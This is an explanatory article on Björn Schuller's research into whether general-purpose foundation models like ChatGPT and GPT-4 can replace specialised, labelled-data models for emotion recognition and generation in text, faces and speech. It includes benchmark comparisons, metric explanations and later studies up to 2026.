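# Björn Schuller on foundation models, ChatGPT and affective computing

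## Whether emotion tasks still need specialised models

Affective computing is the study and building of systems that recognise, produce or respond to human emotion and related states. Some of these systems look for signs of depression or estimate a driver's stress, but most applications are in robots and computer interfaces that need to detect the user's mood. For most of the field's history, researchers trained a separate, specialised model for each task, using examples that people had labelled. Since 2023 Björn Schuller, a professor in Munich and London, and a changing group of co-authors have argued that general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT are beginning to do the same tasks without this task-specific training.

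Schuller studied electrical engineering and information technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and received his doctorate there in 2006. According to TUM's profile page *Prof. Dr. Björn Schuller*, he has worked at Imperial College London since 2013, held chairs at Passau and then Augsburg between 2014 and 2023, and returned to Munich in 2023 as full professor of health informatics. He also co-founded the audio-analysis company audEERING. Imperial College London lists affective computing, deep learning, audiovisual signal processing and health informatics among his fields.

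Much of Schuller's earlier work was on the method whose decline he now describes. He co-wrote openSMILE (2010), an open-source program that extracts acoustic measurements from recordings, and co-organised the 2009 INTERSPEECH Emotion Challenge. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) describe that challenge as the world's first in recognising emotion from speech.

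The argument about general-purpose models appears in six publications. Mostafa Amin, a doctoral student at Augsburg who also works for the company SyncPilot, is first author of the four ChatGPT studies. Schuller is first author of the disruption paper, which has two versions.

- March 2023: Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023), in *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?*, tried ChatGPT on personality, sentiment and suicidal tendency in text.
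- July 2023: Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023), in *Can ChatGPT's Responses Boost Traditional Natural Language Processing?*, combined ChatGPT's written answers with specialised models.
- August 2023: Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, widened the comparison to 13 problems and added GPT-4. Erik Cambria and Schuller are the other two authors.
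- March 2024: Amin and Schuller (2024), in *On Prompt Sensitivity of ChatGPT in Affective Computing*, measured how far the results depend on the wording of the instruction and on the settings for generating text.
- September 2024: Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Computing Has Changed*, a preprint with eight authors, extended the question to faces and voices.
- January 2026: Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026), in *Affective computing has changed*, published the revised version in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence. They had submitted the paper there in October 2024, and the journal accepted it in November 2025. The month of publication comes from MCML's *Research Group Björn Schuller*, a list kept by the Munich Center for Machine Learning.

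The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a historical record.

### How researchers build a specialised model

FAU-AIBO, the dataset of the 2009 challenge, is an example of the older method. Its makers recorded German children in a "Wizard-of-Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person controls a machine that the participants think is acting by itself. Five expert raters then marked each word for the presence of 11 emotional or communicative states. The researchers grouped the words into 18,216 short chunks and merged the states into either two labels (negative and non-negative) or five (anger, emphatic, neutral, motherese and a remainder).

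The next step was to turn each chunk into a row of numbers that a model could be trained on. In the early work, experts chose which numbers to use. For speech they chose measures of pitch, rhythm and the sound spectrum. For faces they used texture filters and Action Units, a catalogue of facial muscle movements. For text they counted words after removing word endings and the most common words. A statistical classifier, often a support vector machine, then learned which patterns of numbers went with which label. Finally, researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training data. The challenge used recordings from one school for training and from a second school for testing.

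Accuracy is the share of test items that a model labels correctly, and it can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 texts are positive and 20 are negative, a model that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 80%. Unweighted average recall (UAR) counts rare and common classes equally. It averages the recall for each class, which is the share of that class's items that the model labels correctly. With K classes and recalls r₁ to r_K, UAR = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K. The model in the example labels 100% of the positive texts and 0% of the negative ones correctly, so its UAR is 50%. Random guessing gives a UAR of about 50% with two classes and 14.3% with seven.

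UAR has been the standard measure in speech emotion recognition since the 2009 challenge because emotional data are usually imbalanced. In FAU-AIBO, for example, neutral speech far outweighs everything else. Imbalance is just as much a problem in text. In the July 2023 study, Amin and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model to judge whether speakers scored high or low on openness. It reached 66.8% accuracy, but 1,336 of the 1,997 test clips were labelled "high", and the model's UAR was 50.0% because it labelled almost every clip "high".

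### Why the labels cost so much

Labels are the expensive and doubtful part of emotion data. Researchers can learn what a person feels only from that person's own report, which is subjective, so the field shifted to perceived emotion, meaning what an observer thinks the person is expressing. One observer's judgement is also subjective, so projects pay for several. In the GoEmotions collection of Reddit comments, three or five people labelled each comment. Observers still disagree, and MSP-Podcast, one of the largest public collections of emotional speech, marks some clips "no agreement". Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues followed the usual labels and left these clips out of their four-emotion experiments. A score on such data measures how well a model does only on clips where people could agree.

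Privacy limits the supply of data on spontaneous emotion, and for years researchers used actors instead. Acted emotion is easier to obtain, but it is also easier to recognise. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained a model on podcast speech that reached a UAR of 60.9% on other podcast clips and 80.6% on EmoDB, a set of acted German recordings not used in its training. They attribute the higher score to acted emotion being so prototypical. A model trained only on actors has difficulty with real speech and real faces, which contain a subtlety that its training data lacked.

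Material from the internet eased the shortage, usually with cheaper labels. For the First Impressions dataset, which supplied the personality labels in the ChatGPT studies, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of 15-second YouTube clips and judged which speaker showed more of a given trait. A statistical model turned the comparisons into scores between 0 and 1. The suicide dataset in the same studies used no raters. Its Reddit posts are labelled suicidal if they come from the forums "SuicideWatch" or "depression", and non-suicidal if they come from "teenagers", regardless of content, so a fair number of the labels are presumably wrong.

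### Three disruptions

Schuller and colleagues describe the field's history as one in which human work was gradually removed from this process. The first disruption was deep learning, in the early 2010s. Given enough labelled data, neural networks with many layers could learn useful measurements directly from raw pixels or a picture of the sound spectrum, so experts chose network designs instead of designing the measurements themselves.

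The second disruption, automated architecture search, was meant to automate that choice too. A search program proposes a network design, measures how well it performs and uses the result to propose a better one. In principle, anyone with labelled emotional data could leave both the measurements and the design to the machine. Schuller and colleagues concede that researchers have noticed and exploited this approach much less.

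Labelled data were still needed, but Schuller and his co-authors suggest that the third disruption may remove that need too. Large models trained on general material have begun to show emotional abilities, so "even specialised annotated affective data for training the models may no longer be needed". They add that carefully labelled data are still crucial for testing, a proviso they kept in the 2026 version.

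Even with that proviso, a general model needs far fewer labelled images. The part of AffectNet (a collection of face photographs) that they used has 283,894 training images and 3,500 validation images, and testing a general model without training it on this dataset requires only the 3,500. The remaining labels are no more certain, though. If observers cannot agree on what a face expresses, a score against their majority view is equally doubtful for specialised and general models.

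To estimate how much the earlier disruptions had improved results for speech, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, Schuller among them, trained 43 models from 15 years of research under the same conditions. On the two-class version of FAU-AIBO, the winners of 2009 had reached a UAR of 70.3%. The best modern network reached 71.7%, even after the researchers deliberately picked the settings that did best on the test data. On the five-class version, the figure rose from 41.7% to 45.4%. The gain was clearer on the podcast data. Under identical settings, the best network using hand-made measurements scored 50.5%, while a later one that took raw audio as input scored 57.0%, although its earlier training had not included that dataset. Across all 43 models, the year of publication had almost no correlation with the score.

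They call the outcome inconclusive. Different settings could change the ranking, and they tested no model that joins audio to a large language model. Still, on the 2009 data at least, the first disruption seems to have changed who does the work much more than it changed the results. A third disruption could follow the same pattern. A general model that only matched a specialised one would still save most of the labelling.

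### Foundation models and emergence

Amin and colleagues opened the March 2023 study by asking whether researchers will need to train extra models for tasks such as recognising personality or sentiment. They took their terms from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can be used for many tasks. The training is often self-supervised, which means that the model learns without human-written labels, for example by predicting a missing word.

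Training at this scale leads to homogenisation and emergence. Homogenisation means that most developers adapt the same few models, because these work well across many tasks and training a separate one would cost each team too much. Emergence is the ability to do a task for which the model had no specific training. Amin and colleagues looked for what they call "full" emergence, where the model needs no additional training. The usual test is zero-shot, meaning that the model gets an instruction, such as to name the emotion in a sentence, but no worked examples.

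Homogenisation alone would not make specialised models obsolete, because a specialised model can be built on a foundation model. In July 2023 Amin and colleagues listed RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in its base version, among the foundation models, alongside GPT-4. They also built the strongest specialised models in their experiments on RoBERTa. They used it to turn each text into 768 numbers, then trained a small network on labelled examples to convert those numbers into an answer. Their comparison of ChatGPT with RoBERTa therefore has a foundation model on both sides. ChatGPT is far larger and was trained to follow instructions, but only the RoBERTa system learned from labelled examples of the task.

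A good zero-shot score does not establish that an ability is emergent unless the training data lacked examples of the task. Schuller and colleagues ruled out the audio model Qwen-Audio as a test case because its makers had trained it on labelled emotional speech. For models trained on data from all over the internet, they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the test material was absent. Such data contamination can inflate a score, so an ability may appear emergent when the model was trained on the answers.

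Schuller has made much the same argument about labelled data for sound in general. In *Computer Audition Disrupted 2.0*, a 2023 talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he argued that emergence makes it "partially unnecessary" to collect data for each listening task and train a model on them. There he counted foundation models as the second major disruption, treating learned measurements and learned designs as a single earlier one, so his numbering is evidently loose. He also expected people to keep fine-tuning foundation models and combining them with traditional methods, which leaves some room for specialised training.

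Two years later, *Computer Audition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Tsangko and colleagues, 2025), an overview co-authored by Schuller, described the field as moving towards single models that handle many tasks and draw on knowledge from text and images. Work on emotion in speech was slower to follow, and in 2024 Schuller and colleagues had titled their section on it "The Speech Modality Has (Not Yet) Changed".

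## How ChatGPT did against specialised models on text

In early 2023 ChatGPT was available only through its website, so Amin and colleagues entered their questions by hand. The site processed about 25 to 35 requests an hour, which kept the March 2023 study small. It covered 359 tweets for sentiment, 496 Reddit posts for suicidal tendency and 509 transcripts of First Impressions clips for personality.

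The researchers tried several wordings for the prompt. When they asked directly, ChatGPT often replied that it had too little information to judge. When they asked "Can you guess", it sometimes replied that it could not. They settled on "What is your guess", added that the answer did not have to be correct, and told ChatGPT not to show a warning. For personality, they asked for "low" or "high" on each of the "big five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

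Three specialised models, trained on 1.44 million labelled tweets, about 138,000 Reddit posts and 6,000 clips, were given the same test. The strongest used RoBERTa. Another used Word2Vec, an older method that represents each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers, and averaged these lists over the text. The simplest, a "bag of words" model, only counted how often each of 10,000 common words occurred.

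| Accuracy (%) | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word2Vec | Bag of words | Always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 85.5 | 85.0 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| Suicidal tendency | 92.7 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 66.7 |
| Openness | 46.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 57.4 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Extraversion | 55.2 | 66.0 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Agreeableness | 44.8 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
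| Neuroticism | 47.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 53.8 |

The last column is derived from the class sizes. ChatGPT's lead over RoBERTa on sentiment amounts to about two tweets, too few to show which model is better.

### What the suicide and personality scores measure

On suicidal tendency RoBERTa led by 4.7 points, and the difference is larger than it looks. The test had 165 positive posts and 331 negative ones. An accuracy of 92.7% means that ChatGPT made 36 errors, made up of x missed positive posts and y false alarms. Its UAR (the average of the recalls for the two classes) was 91.2%, which gives a second equation:

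x + y = 36

x/165 + y/331 = 2 × (1 − 0.912) = 0.176

Solving for ChatGPT's errors gives about 22 missed posts (13% of the positive posts) and 14 false alarms. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives about 4 missed posts (about 2%) and 9 false alarms. Missed posts matter most in a tool for finding people at risk.

However, the labels record only which forum a post came from, so ChatGPT could correctly find no suicidal thoughts in a post about depression and still be marked wrong because of where it was posted. RoBERTa was trained on 138,000 posts to tell these forums apart, so some of its advantage may come from training on this dataset.

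Personality was hard for the models to judge because they had only a transcript, while the crowd workers who labelled the clips could see and hear the speaker. RoBERTa's accuracy on openness was 66.0%, about three more clips right than if it had answered "high" every time. Its UAR was 50.9% and ChatGPT's was 50.1%, so both were close to chance at telling open speakers from the rest. ChatGPT's accuracy was 20 points lower because it answered "low" for roughly 60% of the clips, when 65% of the labels were "high". RoBERTa did learn something about other traits, such as extraversion, where its UAR was 62.3% against ChatGPT's 54.0%.

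### Two conclusions from one table

Amin and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had shown genuine emergence, which could make collecting task-specific databases "increasingly obsolete". This is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion, that its performance was "not particularly impressive" because in almost all cases it did not differ significantly from that of the bag-of-words model.

ChatGPT did worse than that in the paper's table. The bag of words was significantly more accurate on three of the seven labels (openness, agreeableness and neuroticism), and ChatGPT was not significantly more accurate on any. By UAR, the bag of words was significantly better on two.

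The first conclusion holds only if modest accuracy is enough. ChatGPT matched the bag-of-words model at detecting suicidal tendency without using any of the 138,000 labelled posts, so someone content with that accuracy could have skipped the labelling. But RoBERTa, trained on those posts, made about a third as many errors. Only the sentiment result suggests that a database had become unnecessary, and that test used only 359 tweets.

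A model that is no better overall than another can still improve the other's results if the two make different mistakes. In July 2023, Amin and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain each answer briefly, turned the explanations into numbers, and combined them with the numbers for the original text. On 3,000 tweets, accuracy rose from 77.8% for RoBERTa alone to 82.6% for the best combination. The explanations alone reached 80.3%. The gain was under one percentage point for detecting suicidal tendency, and no combination beat RoBERTa's average of 64.1% for personality.

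### Thirteen problems and 34 set-ups

By August 2023, researchers could query OpenAI's models from a program. Amin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and the newer GPT-4 on 13 problems in 34 set-ups. In their instructions, they described the model as an expert, listed the permitted answers and, for most tasks, told it not to explain its answers. They compared the GPT models with specialised networks, including one that learned from the labelled texts alone and a stronger one that used the numbers RoBERTa produced for each piece of the text.

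In 11 of the set-ups the labels are scores, such as a joy score between 0 and 1. Amin and colleagues expected a language model to favour round values like 0.1 or 0.2. It would also not know how the annotators had used the scale, which a specialised model learns in training. They therefore replaced scores with comparisons:

1. From N texts with scores y, they drew M = 4N pairs (a, b).
2. They asked the model which text in each pair expressed more joy.
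3. An answer was correct if it agreed with whether yₐ > y_b.

The 714 texts in the joy test give 2,856 questions, whereas comparing every text with every other would take 254,541. The researchers chose the pairs using a "small-world" graph, a network in which a few links per item connect everything by short routes. Random guessing gets half the pairs right. The method tests only the order of the texts, so a model can do well without being able to rate how joyful either text is. In principle, the method can also score a new text by comparing it with the middle of a ranked list and repeatedly halving the range, but the researchers did not try this.

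| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy (pairs) | 74.1 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| Toxic comments | 87.4 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Sentiment | 80.5 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Suicidal tendency | 89.5 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 59.6 | 88.4 | 95.6 |
| Sarcasm | 59.1 | 66.7 | 90.7 |
| Engagement (pairs) | 51.9 | 54.2 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than RoBERTa in 8 of the 34 set-ups and had the higher UAR in 11. Amin and colleagues tested significance only against GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's three-point lead on joy is more than chance. RoBERTa was well ahead of both OpenAI models on sentiment, where the March results had been nearly tied.

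They wrote that the ChatGPT models do well on longer texts. They based this on GPT-4 having the highest accuracy at detecting stress in full Reddit posts, with 93.3% against RoBERTa's 89.9%. But RoBERTa led by 86.2% to 78.6% on unweighted average recall (UAR), so the finding depends on the measure used.

### Explicit and implicit signals

In the journal version, Amin and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicitly the text expresses what the model has to detect. Joy and toxicity are usually explicit in the wording. Sarcasm, personality and engagement (here, which of two tweets got more retweets) are implicit, so a reader has to infer them. To predict the next word, a language model has to learn which emotional words fit which context, so it gets practice with explicit emotion. For toxicity, they add that OpenAI had tuned its models to recognise harmful text.

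The explanation fits much of the table, but not all. Suicidal tendency and sentiment are fairly explicit, and RoBERTa won both. The authors class subjectivity as implicit, yet GPT-4 scored almost 29 points higher than GPT-3.5 on it, far more than the "minor improvement" they describe. Their definition is also partly circular, because it counts labels as implicit if human annotators would not easily agree on them, and such labels are hard for any model to predict.

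Another possible explanation is that some labels depend on patterns specific to the dataset, which a model can learn only from training examples. The sarcastic headlines come from the satirical site The Onion and the others from HuffPost, so a network trained on 18,709 of them can learn each outlet's style. Retweets depend on who posted and who was following. A model given only an instruction can't learn these patterns, even if it processes language well.

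The specialised models could also have been stronger. Amin and colleagues used RoBERTa as it was, without fine-tuning it for each task. They argue that a simple baseline shows a large model's limits more objectively, since losing to a complex one would be unsurprising. Fine-tuning would also have been tedious across 475 training runs. The lack of fine-tuning makes RoBERTa's wins more convincing, but GPT-4's wins do not show that it could beat the best specialised models of the time.

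The journal version ends by predicting that future foundation models "may likely replace specialised models in many of the affective tasks". For the time being, it still advised using specialised models for the best performance.

### How much the wording matters

All these scores depend on the prompt. In March 2024 Amin and Schuller gave a later version of GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 texts per task with differently worded instructions. Adding the sentence "You are a world-class expert at sarcasm detection" raised accuracy on sarcasm from 62.2% to 72.1%. That figure excludes the roughly 4% of replies that were unusable, but counting them all as errors would still give 69%. When the researchers also added rules about the format of the answer, accuracy fell back to 63.2%. They had used this longer kind of prompt in the 13-task study, so GPT-3.5's sarcasm score there may have been several points too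 low. RoBERTa scored 91.8% on the same headlines, far above GPT-3.5 with any of the prompts.

The expert sentence did not help everywhere. Combined with an instruction to work step by step, it lowered accuracy on toxicity from 80.7% to 71.4%. Telling the model that it was a confused person who knew little about the problem lowered toxicity accuracy from 87.9% to 67.2%, and calling it an expert in Python programming lowered it almost as much. Adding "Take a deep breath" or "I will be fired" made little difference.

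They also varied the temperature T, which controls how random the generated text is. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a value l, and the probability of choosing token k is

pₖ = exp(lₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ/T)

A low temperature (T) makes the model almost certain to choose the most likely token, while a high T makes the tokens' probabilities more equal. Accuracy was best at a T of 0.3 or below. The fusion study had used 1.0, so its ChatGPT answers were probably not the best the model could give.

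Step-by-step instructions slightly improved GPT-3.5's results on sentiment but worsened them on toxicity, and such instructions are still unreliable with current models. In *Emo-Jev*, Zhang and Yu (2026) tested them with five of these models on eight datasets for sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humour. Scores rose in 17 of the 40 comparisons and fell in 23.

### Newer models on the same kinds of task

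By late 2026 the forecast had largely come true for recognising basic emotions, but not for every task in the 2023 studies. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It tested how well models sorted social-media texts from ten datasets in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. Its specialised models were properly fine-tuned, unlike the RoBERTa of 2023. The three best zero-shot systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, averaged only about one point lower on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and weights each emotion equally.

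Results on single datasets varied widely around that average, with either approach winning by up to 22 points. The researchers could not rule out an average gap of four or five points. But when they tested the specialised models on a dataset other than the one used for fine-tuning, the zero-shot systems won by 8 to 15 points. A team with no labelled data of its own would have to use a specialised model in this way, so the general model is now the better choice for it.

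Finer distinctions are harder. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four smaller zero-shot language models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 28 categories of GoEmotions. They measured how far each model's spread of answers was from the spread of human judgements, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. RoBERTa scored 0.30 and the zero-shot models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. The zero-shot models agreed best with people on gratitude and love, which are expressed in obvious words, and poorly on approval and realisation, which depend on context. This supports the explicit/implicit distinction well, at least for models of that size.

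Fine-tuning also still helped in estimating the strength of an emotion in *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), where a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters beat zero-shot GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Those two models are now old, and the fine-tuned model was itself built on a general language model.

Results on mental health are mixed. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 score of 98.6% on explicit Reddit posts, while GPT-5 reached only about 80%. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) found that a leading general model slightly outperformed a specialised model with 110 million parameters, scoring 0.846 against 0.831.

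Huynh and Pham also tested how much the models relied on the names of conditions. In their data, 69.3% of the posts labelled as anxiety contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the condition names from the posts and reran the models, F1 fell by between 8.6 and 25.4 points, with the largest drop for a fine-tuned model and the smallest for a leading general model used zero-shot. High scores for specialised models on forum data, including RoBERTa's on suicidal tendency in 2023, may therefore depend heavily on keywords.

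General models have clearly improved at detecting sarcasm, although the datasets differ. The best model in Zhang and Yu's tests, Qwen 3.7 Plus, correctly classified 87.1% of one set of 784 texts, and GPT-6 Luna correctly classified 79.0%. Zhang and Yu did not train a specialised model for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the 2023 gap has closed.

Results on personality have changed least. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports correlations below 0.30 between the models' estimates and people's Big Five scores, with agreement barely above chance. Ordinary conversation may contain too little evidence, since general models can infer an unstated emotion when the text supplies the facts. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories that gave a character's goal, how much control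 the character felt, and what happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing among four emotions, matched the majority of human participants 62% of the time, while individual participants matched the majority 64% of the time.

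## Making and recognising emotion in faces, sentences and speech

The ChatGPT studies covered text and mainly tested recognition. In the disruption paper, Schuller and colleagues added faces and voices, and asked whether general models can produce emotion. They planned two tests. In the generation test, a model makes images or sentences meant to express a given emotion, and a separate classifier labels them. In the recognition test, a general model labels an existing dataset zero-shot. Both tests use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise) plus a neutral state. Random guessing among the seven labels scores 14.3%.

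### Generated faces

The researchers made the faces with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model that turns a written description into an image. Each prompt specified the face's age, sex, skin tone and emotion, and one of four styles. Three ages, two sexes and three skin tones gave 18 demographic groups. The researchers named each emotion twice, as in "anger and rage", to get stronger expressions. A second, "negative" prompt listed what the model should avoid, such as blur and the other three styles.

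One annotator then removed images that showed disfigured faces or nudity, had an implausible style or did not fit the prompt. The scores therefore cover only the 3,900 images that remained.

To choose a classifier, the researchers compared several on 3,500 real photographs from AffectNet. Support vector machines trained on measurements of facial muscles reached at most 29.7%. A Vision Transformer, a neural network that takes the raw image as input, reached 43.9%, so they used it to label the generated faces.

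| Style | Images | Accuracy (%) | UAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic | 1,360 | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| Cartoon | 947 | 43.9 | 38.3 |
| Anime | 775 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| 3D animation | 818 | 57.5 | 49.5 |

Neutral and happy faces scored best in every style. Recall for most of the other emotions was below 50%, and the classifier often labelled those faces "neutral". Schuller and colleagues suggest that the image generator was trained on too few examples of the rarer emotions. But the classifier also mislabelled more than half of the real photographs, so its errors may explain the low scores.

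A rough calculation shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Suppose that a share g of the generated faces show the requested emotion, and that the classifier recognises these as often as it does real ones (43.9%). For the remaining faces, suppose it gives the requested label only by chance (14.3%). Then

UAR = 43.9g + 14.3(1 − g)

The photorealistic faces have a UAR of 30.9%, which gives g = 56%. The 3D faces have a UAR of 49.5%, which gives g = 119%, an impossible value. The 3D faces must therefore be easier to classify than real ones, perhaps because animated expressions are exaggerated. Synthetic photographs may also be harder to classify than real ones, in which case 56% is too low.

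### Recognising emotion in photographs

For the recognition test, the researchers gave the same 3,500 photographs to LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. It labelled 39.3% correctly, compared with 43.9% for the Vision Transformer. The researchers took LLaVA's result as a sign of emergence, because nobody had trained it specifically to recognise emotions.

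However, the Vision Transformer was trained on a different collection of faces, FER-2013, so its 43.9% reflects how well a specialised model does on a dataset other than its own. The researchers did not test a neural network trained on AffectNet's own training images, which would have been a stronger baseline. The result is still useful to a team with no labelled faces, which would have lost less than five percentage points by choosing LLaVA over this ready-made classifier.

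The researchers also tried describing the faces in words. They used a program called OpenFace to extract Action Units (catalogued facial muscle movements) and gave these as text to LLaMA2, a language model from Meta. LLaMA2's accuracy was between 13.4% and 18.7%, close to chance. Adding the Action Units to LLaVA's image prompt lowered its accuracy from 39.3% to 20.5%. The Action Units may have been inaccurate, since OpenFace has more difficulty with everyday photographs than with posed ones.

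### Rewritten sentences

The text test began with 122 neutral sentences about everyday and professional matters. Three open language models (LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral) rewrote each sentence to express each of the six emotions. After the researchers discarded two corrupted sentences, 2,194 remained.

Many of the results were not subtle. When asked to add surprise to "The weather is clear and sunny", Mixtral began its version with "Wow! What a surprise!" A classifier can recognise such sentences from a single word. In the 2024 preprint, Schuller and colleagues noted that the models tended to exaggerate and adopt an over-dramatic style, but they dropped this remark from the 2026 version.

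Even so, the RoBERTa classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on GoEmotions, the collection of labelled Reddit comments, made many errors. It recognised at least 80% of the happy sentences from each model, but it mislabelled 53.3% of LLaMA2's disgusted sentences as angry, along with 23.8% of Mistral's and 29.5% of Mixtral's. It labelled fewer than 3% of each model's angry sentences as disgusted. It also labelled many sentences neutral, including 43.4% of Mixtral's fearful ones, although none was meant to be.

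Schuller and colleagues conclude that the generating models do not express the subtler negative emotions distinctly enough. Their other results suggest that the problem was at least partly in how RoBERTa labelled the generated sentences. RoBERTa was trained on 3,878 angry comments but only 498 disgusted ones, and it recognised 44.7% of the disgust in real comments. GPT-4 labelled the same generated sentences and scored highly on all six emotions.

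The researchers used GPT-4 to approximate human judgement, but this approximation is also doubtful. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for comments in GoEmotions only 42.7% of the time. Two language models may associate disgust with the same wording even when people do not.

In 2024 the researchers promised to collect human ratings, which would settle the matter, but in the 2026 version this was still a plan. An intended emotion is an unreliable substitute for a human rating, as Gandhi and colleagues found when they checked their own generated stories with 567 people. In one set of stories, participants agreed with the majority of the other participants about a character's emotion 69.4% of the time, but with the label Gandhi's team had assigned from psychological theory only 41.5% of the time.

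The missing ratings also limit what researchers can do with the generated data. Schuller and colleagues hope it will make emotional datasets cheaper to build, but they expect it to show prototypical emotions with little variety. A model trained only on such data might do badly on real people, much as models trained on actors do. They have not yet checked whether the generated faces express emotion equally well across the 18 demographic groups.

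### Is a 15-point gap competitive?

To test how well general models recognise emotion in text, the researchers gave them 4,590 test comments from GoEmotions. They had merged its 27 emotions into Ekman's six, so annoyance, for example, counted as anger.

| Model | UAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | 14.3 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 42.2 | 42.4 |
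| Mistral | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Mixtral | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.7 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4 | 47.0 | 42.7 |
| BiLSTM (trained on GoEmotions) | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned on GoEmotions) | 62.8 | 69.2 |

The first row is derived from the class sizes: 1,606 of the comments are neutral.

Schuller and colleagues call the GPT models' performance "competitive", since the models came within about 15 points of RoBERTa without training on this task. The UAR results give this some support. GPT-3.5 covered about 69% of the distance between chance and RoBERTa, so it could clearly tell the emotions apart.

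The word is hard to defend on accuracy. GPT-4 was only 7.7 percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "neutral", and it made nearly twice as many errors as RoBERTa. Both GPT models were also less accurate than the BiLSTM, an older and simpler type of network trained on the same labelled comments.

GPT-4 trailed RoBERTa most on surprise, neutral and happy comments, where its recall was 27 to 35 points lower. On disgust, its recall was 21 points higher. Part of the gap may come from the labels. GPT-4 recognised only 38.4% of the neutral comments, but it was given no examples to show how much feeling GoEmotions raters required before they stopped calling a comment neutral. RoBERTa could learn this from 12,823 neutral training comments. The 2026 comparisons showed that newer general models have since nearly caught up with specialised ones on basic emotions in text.

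### Why speech had "(not yet) changed"

The researchers ran no experiments on speech because they found no suitable model. A fair test of emergence required a model that accepted both audio and text and had been trained on speech but not on emotion labels. AnyMAL, X-InstructBLIP and ModaVerse accepted audio but had not been trained on speech. Qwen-Audio had been trained on emotion labels, and the developers of X-LLM had not released their trained model.

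Speech generation had similar problems. UniAudio, a general audio generator, could not produce emotional speech without fine-tuning. PromptTTS 2 followed written descriptions of a voice, but emotion was not among the features a user could control. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o speaking with emotion, but Schuller and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation.

They expected suitable models soon. The 2026 version still discusses the same models and repeats that its authors know of none that can analyse emotional speech zero-shot. That claim was out of date before the journal accepted the paper in November 2025. A month earlier, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, had tested five models that accept speech, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The caution has held up better on whether such models recognise emotion well.

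### Words and tone of voice

Speech carries emotion in both the words and the voice, and a model that follows only the words is analysing text. Chen and colleagues separated the two by using recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. From the audio alone, the five models tested identified between 16.5% and 34.9% of the emotions, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Adding a transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 34.9% to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral wording outweighed the voice.

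Laughs, sighs and other sounds without words were even harder. The models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always giving the most common label. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, did worst on these sounds.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Emotion Graphs for Compositional Prompting in Zero-Shot Speech Emotion Recognition*, also attribute poor results on emotion to weak modelling of the voice. They improved accuracy by measuring seven acoustic features, such as pitch and speech rate, and adding them to the prompt. This method partly brings back the hand-made measurements of early affective computing. It helped with speech, although the equivalent for faces had worsened LLaVA's results.

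*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison with specialised models, tested two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 datasets in 15 languages. Both scored lower than specialised models on all 30 datasets that had published results for such models, even with the best of five prompts for each dataset. Prompt wording affected scores even more than it had for ChatGPT. On one dataset, Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 varied by 49 points between prompts.

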